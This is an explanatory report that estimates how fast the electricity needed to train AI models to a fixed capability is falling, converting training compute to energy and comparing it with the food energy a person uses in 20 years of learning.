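# The falling energy cost of training AI to a fixed capability level, compared with a human lifetime of learning

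## What is being compared, and in what units?

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model means running a program over a large body of data to adjust the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds. The electricity needed to train a model to a level of performance that another has already reached falls from year to year, because researchers find methods that need fewer arithmetic operations and chip makers sell processors that use less energy for each one. A person also uses energy while learning, in the form of food, so the two amounts can be compared in the same unit.

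Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, drew this comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at an event *The Indian Express* hosted alongside the India AI Impact Summit. Asked about electricity, he said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He counted 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time, then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark, according to *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

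Altman also said that AI had "probably" caught up with people in energy efficiency, but he was talking about answering questions once a model is trained. He complained that critics compare all the energy used to train a model with the energy one person uses to answer one query. He said the fair test compares a person answering a query with a trained model answering it. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* quotes his complaint at more length.

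For short chatbot questions, the claim is plausible. In June 2025, Altman had estimated that a ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. A human brain, at 20 watts, uses 0.34 watt-hours in a minute and 0.6 in a little under two. Someone who needs longer than that to write a comparable reply uses more energy than the chatbot. The claim is weaker for agents that work through long tasks, because they use substantially more energy per request. These figures do not compare the efficiency of training, where Altman did not say that AI had caught up.

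### Energy and operations

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A device that draws one watt for an hour uses one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a million watt-hours, or 3.6 billion joules. By Ostrovsky's figures, the average American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day, so one MWh would last it about five weeks.

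The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data (2025) defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the form in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers quote. Ostrovsky puts recent training runs at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) at around 10²⁶ FLOP, and notes that companies use many times that amount on experiments and on models they never release.

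Outsiders can often estimate training compute without access to the machines. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of models, gives a rule of thumb for language models of six FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers) for each piece of training text. Passing a piece of text forward through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find the corrections takes about four more. When a developer publishes too little for this count, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and an assumed utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI puts the uncertainty in its estimates at a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models and about 31 either way for cases like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, where its figure rests on secondhand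 reports.

### Holding capability fixed

A trend in the resources used to train "a model" isn't useful, because each generation of models can do more than the last. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, instead chose a past result and measured how much computation later networks needed to match it. They used the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a standard test made of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer floating-point operations (FLOP) than AlexNet to reach that score.

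The result depends on the exact target. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown note that they would have reported a 30-fold gain if its training had stopped there. Lowering the target by 0.3 percentage points removes about a third of the measured progress.

Language models have no single standard test like ImageNet, so the fixed level has to be a score on some chosen test or the overall ability of a named older model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts models into buckets by estimated capability, finds the first model in each bucket whose training compute is known, and looks for later models that match it with less compute. It also measures how much more capable models become each year at fixed compute, but that rate is of little use for estimating energy. The yearly fall in compute at fixed capability is more useful for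 predicting when a given capability will take little energy to train. Estimates of that fall vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which over three years would compound to reductions of 27-fold and 216,000-fold.

### From operations to electricity

One identity converts training compute into energy:

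Energy = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per joule × utilisation) × overhead

Peak FLOP per joule is the chip's rated speed in FLOP per second divided by its rated power in watts, since a watt is one joule per second. Overhead covers everything in the building that draws power besides the chips, including the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. Engineers express the cooling and power-delivery part as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment.

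*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives every input for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model OpenAI released in 2020.

| Term | How it comes about | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total FLOP in the run | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Peak FLOP per joule | 125 trillion FLOP per second ÷ 300 watts | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Utilisation | 24.6 of 125 trillion FLOP per second | 19.7% |
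| Overhead | 330 watts measured ÷ 300 rated, × PUE of 1.10 | 1.21 |

The first three lines give 3.8 trillion joules, or 1,064 MWh, and the overhead brings that to 1,287 MWh. Patterson and colleagues reached the same total by multiplying hours of training by number of processors, average power per processor and PUE. Both calculations use the same measurements, so the match doesn't independently confirm the total. It does mean that starting from FLOP leaves nothing out, and this starting point allows the method to cover models that nobody has trained yet.

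Two of the four terms, utilisation and overhead, are less certain than they look. Epoch AI takes 30% to 50% as the typical utilisation for large runs, well above GPT-3's. Estimates of overhead vary. Epoch AI's database uses 1.82 for the server, based on an Nvidia machine that draws 10.2 kilowatts to run eight 700-watt chips, and a PUE of 1.08, which together give 1.97. For the newest AI data centres, Epoch AI multiplies 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for the network and other equipment and 1.4 for the building to get 2.44. That product is for a facility at peak load, when cooling demand is highest, and it uses rated power, whereas Patterson and colleagues used the average power that the GPT-3 run drew. A careless choice of these values could change an answer by a factor of two, which matters less than the disagreement over how fast the required compute falls.

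Better methods reduce the training compute in the identity, and better chips raise the peak FLOP per joule that divides it, so the two savings multiply. Halving the compute and doubling the chips' efficiency together cut the energy to a quarter. Hernandez and Brown made the same point about algorithms and hardware in 2020.

Patterson and colleagues give a small example at roughly constant accuracy, a network that translates English into German. Training the standard design on Nvidia's P100 chips takes 316 kilowatt-hours in an average American data centre and 221 in Google's Iowa data centre, which uses less energy for cooling. The Evolved Transformer, a redesigned network that is slightly more accurate, takes 185 on the same chips in Iowa and 30 on Google's own processors there. The three changes cut energy use by factors of 1.43, 1.19 and 6.2, which multiply to 10.5.

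The Evolved Transformer, the middle step, needs 1.56 times fewer FLOP than the standard design, but on the P100 it cuts electricity use by a factor of only 1.19. The chips ran it at 4.7 trillion FLOP per second instead of 6.7 trillion, so utilisation fell from 35% to 25% and most of the saving disappeared. Treating a fall in FLOP as an equal fall in electricity assumes that the newer method keeps the chips just as busy.

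### The energy a person uses while learning

An adult brain burns about 415 kilocalories a day, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. That is about 20 watts, since a kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the same power, based on about 400 kilocalories a day. For the whole body, *But won’t we run out of data*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives 60 to 80 watts at rest and about 100 watts including physical activity. Running at 100 watts takes roughly 2,070 kilocalories of food a day.

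Twenty years contain about 175,300 hours. The two budgets follow:

- Brain only: 20 watts × 175,300 hours = 3.5 million watt-hours, or 3.5 MWh.
- Whole body: 100 watts × 175,300 hours = 17.5 million watt-hours, or 17.5 MWh.

An average American household uses the smaller amount in four months and the larger in about 20 months. Neither amount includes the energy that went into teachers, schools or evolution.

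The whole-body budget is the closer comparison, because the identity includes the energy used by an AI model's servers and cooling as well as its chips, and a brain depends on a heart, lungs and gut to supply it. It also fits Altman's phrase about all the food a person eats. The brain-only budget is harder for AI to match, and it suits readers who think the energy used in walking about shouldn't count towards learning. With either budget, the comparison counts the food energy used by the body and the electricity used by the data centre, but not the sunlight, fertiliser and fuel used to produce them.

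Assuming a constant 20 watts for the brain or 100 watts for the whole body is a simplification. A newborn's brain uses about 120 kilocalories a day, or 6 watts. That is 75% of the infant's energy intake, so the whole body uses about 8 watts, and the 17.5 MWh budget overstates what a growing child needs. The ratio between the budgets is more accurate. They give the brain a fifth of the body's energy, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts its share at 19% to 24% of an adult's resting energy. These errors matter little to the comparison because GPT-3's 1,287 MWh is about 370 times the brain-only budget and 73 times the whole-body one.

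### An old capability, or a human one

The crossing date for a given capability is the date when training a model to that level would take no more energy than one of these budgets. The calculation is fairly well posed for GPT-3's level because the starting energy is known, and the remaining unknown is how long the two declines take to reduce it by a factor of 73 or 370.

A run that reproduces GPT-3 on 17.5 MWh uses about as much energy as a person does in 20 years, but GPT-3 does not have the abilities of a 20-year-old, so the answer is not the date at which a machine learns with as little energy as a person. Ostrovsky writes that the money and energy needed to train a model of a given capability are falling rapidly, but that growth in model size outweighs the savings. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train frontier models has been doubling every year, while AI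 hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If utilisation and overhead have stayed roughly constant, the rate of computation in those runs has been growing about 2.8-fold a year.

Whether AI can be trained to human-level ability with as much energy as a human uses is a separate and harder question. Physics at least doesn't rule it out. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that because people run on 100 watts, general intelligence can run on about the power of a large light bulb, and the same reasoning covers learning, since people learn on 100 watts too. Estimating when AI might get there requires a definition of human-level ability, the training compute of the first system that meets it, and the rate at which the compute needed for that level falls afterwards. GPT-3's training compute was 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. There is no agreed training compute figure for the level of a human professional,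 and estimates of how much computation the brain performs are a rough substitute.

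## How much less computation does the same performance need each year?

### The historical record, 2012 to 2023

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving on image recognition from 2012 to 2019 comes to about 1.7-fold a year, which means the compute needed to match AlexNet halved roughly every 15 months. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted one statistical model to many published image recognition results, rather than retraining old networks, and estimated a halving every 9 months, or 2.5-fold a year. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fits the data reasonably well, ran from 4 to 25 months. That range includes the earlier 15-month figure, so the two results don't conflict.

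Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The method requires each model's number of parameters, amount of training text, publication date, and score on one of three standard collections of text (the Penn Treebank and two taken from Wikipedia). They had all of these for 231 models. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Its logarithm is the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

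Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the size of its training data:

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more effective every year. A model published in year Y with N parameters performs as if it had N × e^(a × (Y − Y₀)) of them, where Y₀ is a reference year and a is the rate of improvement. Training text gets a similar factor with its own rate. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months.

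Ho and colleagues estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, meaning that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved in the same time. This is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to 3-fold. The confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a reduction of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, including some in which the exponents change, and kept one that did well at predicting results left out of the fit. Over the same period, growth in compute improved language models more than better methods did.

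This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and solve problems, and techniques that help a finished model answer better. The data also stop in 2023, and developers have made large gains in post-training since then, so the total improvement is more likely to be above 3-fold a year than below it.

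### Catching up and pushing forward

"Algorithmic progress" can mean two different rates, and much of the disagreement between recent estimates comes from mixing them.

Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. It can be measured as the time between one developer reaching a certain test score and anyone reaching it with a tenth of the compute. This requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

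Frontier progress is how much the most capable models improve because of better methods rather than more compute. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on training runs that never happened, such as one using 2012 methods and 2025 amounts of compute. Researchers approximate it by training models with the old methods at several small sizes and extrapolating to larger ones.

The crossing date depends on catch-up progress because anyone training a model to, say, GPT-4's level on a human energy budget can use every method and dataset available by then. Those methods need not also help the largest models of the day.

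Catch-up progress is probably faster than frontier progress, for reasons set out in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A follower can train on text that a more capable model produced (distillation is one form of this, and it shifts some of the computation to the other model). A follower also knows that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how the first developer reached it. However, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, matching the gain from a better method there would take an enormous amount of compute, so frontier progress measured in FLOP could be large as well.

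### A common scale for capability: about 6-fold a year

Anson Ho also led *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses models up to GPT-5 and scores on practical tests instead of perplexity. Tests of AI go out of date quickly. A hard mathematics test can't separate two models from 2019, since both score zero, and an easy test can't separate two models from 2025, since both score nearly 100%. The team therefore placed models and tests on a single scale with this formula:

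score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The estimated capability was 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

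A second formula relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

The number k is how much capability rises with a proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Compute and methods have improved together over time, so to separate their effects, the team estimated k within three families of Meta models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). The four models in each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so compute explains the differences in their capability. The average k was 0.168. The team then subtracted k × log F from the capability of every other model to get its b, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models.

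In the formula, if b rises by 0.297 and C stays the same, k × log F has to fall by 0.297. Log F then falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, so the compute needed, F, falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

Most of the uncertainty is in k. The LLaMA 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a saving of 4-fold a year, the original LLaMA family gives 0.18 and 5-fold, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. A lower k raises the estimated saving in two ways. Less of the past improvement is attributed to compute, so b rises faster, and that rise is then divided by a smaller number. The team couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 is so different and is suspicious of it, but had no strong reason to exclude it. The confidence intervals of the three families together span 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

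The team also repeated the calculation in several other ways:

- Counting only the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9-fold.
- Putting distilled models back in gives about 5-fold. The main analysis leaves them out because their own training run doesn't include all the compute behind them.
- Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gives 2.7-fold for the most capable models and 3.5-fold for the ones with the best methods. This is probably too low, because it credits compute with some gains that came from methods.
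- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gives about 20-fold.
- Looking directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute gives a median of about 10-fold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold across ten bands of capability.

The main estimate of 6-fold is the median of these seven central values. The variants aren't independent, since they share most of their data, but the estimate doesn't depend on any single choice.

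The direct approach is the closest to catch-up progress, but the team trusted it least because it can treat differences between companies as a trend. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had made different choices that summer, but reading the gap as a trend would imply that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²) in a year.

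### The least compute at each score: about 16-fold a year

Scher mainly used the direct approach, reasoning that the Rosetta Stone team's preferred method also rests on little data, since k comes from only 12 models.

He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index then averaged ten widely used tests. For a given score, such as 30, he listed every model that reached it and kept those that used less compute than any earlier model on the list. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates, and its slope gives the yearly fall in compute for that score. He repeated this for every fifth point on the index.

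| Index score | Record-setting models | First and last record | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16-fold | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70-fold | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11-fold | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210-fold | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17-fold | 8 |
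| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26-fold | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17-fold | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000-fold | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2-fold | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11-fold | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6-fold | 0 |

The median of the twelve rates is 16-fold a year, a halving every 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the logarithms using weights he chose, with little or no weight on scores with few models, and got 57-fold, a halving every two months. That figure depends heavily on the row for a score of 45, and without it the same weights give 25-fold. The median hardly moves when one row changes, so it is the better summary. Scher adopted neither number and instead expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

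As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). At six FLOP per parameter per token, plus 10% for post-training, it took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, scored higher and took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP by Scher's estimate, 11 times less. At that rate, the saving over a full year would be about 47-fold.

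One pair of models from one company is weak evidence for a general rate, and Scher chose these two partly because both were near the record for efficiency when they came out. The two base models were also very close in ability before post-training, so most of the 11-fold saving was already there at the end of pre-training. The saving therefore doesn't come mainly from the newer model working through a problem in writing before it answers, which the older model doesn't do.

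### Objections to the fast estimates

A critic who debated the analysis with Scher first attributed the result to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make them easy for later models to beat. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted that they weren't driving the result, but still thought the drop in the average was large for removing two data points.

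Grok 3 does distort the estimated fall in compute at a score of 45. It was the first model to reach that score, in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Methods didn't improve tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3, the estimate is still a fall of about 3,000-fold a year, so Grok 3 is not the only problem at this score. Scher tested every score by dropping one record-setter at a time and concluded that outliers were not the main reason for the fast rates. His results support that conclusion for most scores. But at a score of 10, which has only three record-setters, the yearly fall ranges from 1.2-fold to 10-million-fold depending on which one he drops.

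Errors in the compute estimates are a more general problem, because the method selects the lowest estimate at every step. Models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated become record-setters, and overestimates rarely offset this because those models usually drop out of the calculation. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a reduction of about 200-fold a year, partly because of wrong database entries for two small models, which he then corrected. On a line through two models seven months apart, a threefold error in the later model's compute changes the yearly rate by a factor of six or seven. An error of that size is within Epoch AI's margin even for well-documented models.

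Scher responded by recalculating with different sets of compute estimates. Using only the models whose compute Epoch AI rates as "confident" gives a median of 13-fold and a weighted average of 47-fold. Using every model with any estimate gives 70-fold and 55-fold, with implausible values at some scores, including one above 10¹⁶. The critic concluded from this spread that the method is unreliable. Scher distrusted any particular number but still concluded that the rate is well above 3-fold, since even the low results are mostly higher than that. The critic agreed that the rate is well above 3-fold.

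Tuning to tests is harder to rule out. Developers know which tests people watch, and test questions leak into training data over time, so a newer model may score higher than its capabilities justify. Scher accepted both as important limitations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares capability estimates based on tests that leading developers report with estimates based on tests they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, a difference that could easily be chance. The best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so even if the difference is real, it amounts to about a fifth of a year's progress. Correcting for it would lower a fast estimate somewhat but wouldn't turn 16-fold into 3-fold.

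The choice of tests also matters because the Artificial Analysis index contains many recent ones, including tests of using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Older models do badly on these, so a small newer model can match an older one on the index while knowing less. Scher thinks this is reasonable for someone who wants to know how little compute a model needs to do the tasks people care about now, but he notes that how much compute it takes to reproduce everything an older model could do is a different question. The crossing date for GPT-3's or GPT-4's level is closer to the second question, so his rates probably overstate the decline that matters for it.

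The last objection is that newer models do more of their work when they answer. Scher scored reasoning models at their highest reasoning setting, which uses a lot of computation that the training total leaves out. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated around 60 million tokens to complete the whole index, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. Scher replied that the cost of answering is usually small in absolute terms, citing a study in which a language model developed working exploits for software flaws at about $24 each. The critic thought the cost does matter for the hardest tasks that are useful today. The objection has some force in a comparison of the energy used for learning, because a model that is trained with less energy but reasons longer has moved part of its energy use from training to answering, and counting only training energy treats the whole reduction as a saving.

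### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and the critic made checkable predictions, both starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and it scored 65.9 on the index. Scher and the critic each predicted the least training compute that any model would have used to reach a score of 65 a year later.

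| | Central forecast | 80% range | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

Both men expected a model as good as DeepSeek's to need about as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, or less. The critic added that such forecasts tend to overstate real catch-up progress.

The date has passed, but a score of 65 can no longer settle the forecasts because Artificial Analysis has changed its index since the two men made them. According to its September 2026 announcement of version 4.3, the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53 on the new version. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an older and much weaker model, had scored 65.9 on the old one. A fair test would require scoring DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and its later rivals on the same version, and a reliable estimate of each rival's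 training compute. Even then, only an extreme result would have clearly favoured one forecast over the other. It matters more that a sceptic of the method, looking at the same data, also expected a fall of more than tenfold in a year.

### Shared methods and private ones

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much of the difference between models comes from compute, from methods everyone shares, and from methods that particular developers keep to themselves. It uses the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It excludes models that reason at length before answering, so one of the objections to Scher's analysis does not apply.

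Their equation adds up four contributions:

log-odds of the score = 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, the developer term is the same for every model from one company, and the remainder is specific to each model. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.789 to the log-odds.

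The period term rose by 0.692 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). That is equivalent to increasing compute by 0.692 ÷ 0.789 = 0.877 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 7.5. Shared methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly reduction is about 3.4-fold, close to the older estimate based on perplexity.

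The yearly figure is less reliable than it looks. In the intervening period, October 2023 to June 2024, the term was already 0.702. Taken literally, this means all the shared progress happened early and then stopped, which is hard to believe. A likelier explanation is that the equation gives each developer one fixed level of skill for the whole span, so later improvements that a company doesn't share end up in the remainder. With only the 122 models from major developers included, the shared gain fell to about 2.2-fold over the whole span and was too uncertain to distinguish from no gain.

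Differences between developers were much larger. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. The largest gap was 61-fold. Models from the same developer also varied. After adjusting for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

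These gaps help explain why catch-up estimates exceed estimates of shared progress. Catch-up estimates use the most efficient model from any developer, while the period term reflects an average across the field. Mertens and colleagues also measured catch-up. Google's Flan-UL2, trained with about 10^23.1 FLOP, got 16.6% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. Nvidia's Minitron 4B got 18.0% with about 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less, and shared and private methods contributed about equally to the reduction. The data span at most 27 months from the first model to pass 15%, so the compute needed fell at least 5.7-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or more than 50-fold a year, but as with Scher's result, one mistaken estimate for a small model can set the record.

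At the frontier, by contrast, compute accounts for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. Training compute for the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, far more than any gain from methods. The figures for the largest private models are rough outside estimates, but the broad result held when the team removed them. A company can rely much more on better methods to match last year's model than to build the best one, which still takes far more compute than its predecessors did.

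### Pooling the estimates

The most recent attempt to combine the evidence gives a much lower number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a rate of efficiency progress for a model of whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute or more people. He took a weighted average of four estimates:

| Evidence | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
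| Price of answering science questions at a fixed score, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute for language models, from Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image recognition, from Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| The part of the gain in language models that doesn't depend on the size of the run | 1.09-fold | 1/6 |

The average, taken on logarithms, is about 2.5-fold a year, and Tadepalli's range runs from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

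This can't be used directly as the rate for training. Half the weight is on the price of running models, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a given stock of computers could support. The other three estimates average only 1.9-fold, mainly because of the last row, which applies if most improvements help only large training runs. The two remaining training estimates, for language and images, use data that end in 2023 or earlier. None of the four measures catch-up since then, a period in which Scher and the Rosetta Stone team found faster rates.

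For another part of his model, Tadepalli used a more recent estimate from Parker Whitfill and colleagues of about 3.6-fold algorithmic progress a year, with an interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. He concludes that the estimates differ by about a factor of ten, and that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model's main result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

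### Slow, middle and fast rates

The low estimates mostly measure average progress across the field, or progress in pre-training alone. The high estimates measure how quickly the most efficient developer matches a recent score, including gains from post-training and, in some cases, from copying other models. These are more relevant to estimating a crossing date, but they are also more sensitive to errors in individual estimates, and they cover periods of only a few months to two and a half years.

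Three rates cover most of this range. The slow rate, 3-fold a year, is the long-run figure for pre-training and is consistent with shared progress since 2022. The middle rate, 6-fold, is the central estimate on the common scale of capability and is close to the lower bound for matching a fixed MMLU-Pro score. The fast rate, 16-fold, is the median across Scher's scores, near his best guess of 20-fold and the critic's forecast of 13-fold. The weighted average of 57-fold depends too much on a single score to be a good basis for further work.

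The middle rate is the best single choice for projecting several years ahead. A fast rate measured over a year or so can't simply be extended. If the compute needed to train GPT-3 fell 16-fold a year for five years, it would shrink to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one of the chips GPT-3 trained on could perform in about 40 minutes at peak speed. Nobody has shown that a model can learn what GPT-3 learned with so little computation.

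| Rate | Yearly fall in compute | Time to halve | Time to fall 100-fold | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | Ho and colleagues; shared progress in Mertens and colleagues |
| Middle | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
| Fast | 16-fold | 3.0 months | 1.7 years | Median across scores from MIRI |

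## Where do the savings come from, and do they reach small training runs?

The yearly rates of decline come from a period when training runs were also growing, by about 4-fold a year for well-known models. Some methods save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones, so part of the measured decline came from this growth. A run that fits a human energy budget would have to be much smaller, so these methods would save a smaller share of its compute.

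In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual inventions contributed to algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to account for that factor with two kinds of experiment. In ablations, they trained a small model with and without one component and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. In scaling experiments, they trained several designs at many sizes and compared how fast the loss fell as compute grew. The final runs took three days on eight chips of the type OpenAI used for GPT-3.

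### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, the usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory as it goes, so information from far back tends to fade. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares each token directly with the earlier ones, so information doesn't have to pass through a long series of updates. GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since are transformers.

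Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same web text. These formulas fit the results, where C is training compute in FLOP:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

2017-style transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 ÷ C^0.089

The 1.9 is the team's estimate of the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two formulas equal gives the factor by which an LSTM needs more compute than a transformer trained with C:

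saving = C^0.328 ÷ 13,000

The saving is about 14-fold for a transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, 130-fold at 10¹⁹ and 1,300-fold at 10²². It roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute, so the method is scale-dependent. Other methods save the same share at any size, and their formulas would have the same exponent as those of the methods they replace.

### Rebalancing model size and data

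A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into the model. Under their rule, a run with ten times the compute has about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, a rule now called Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a fixed length for the warm-up at the start of training.

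Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from this correction rather than measuring it in training runs, and they assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct. The saving is only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²², and it keeps growing beyond that, so it also depends on scale. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule they used.

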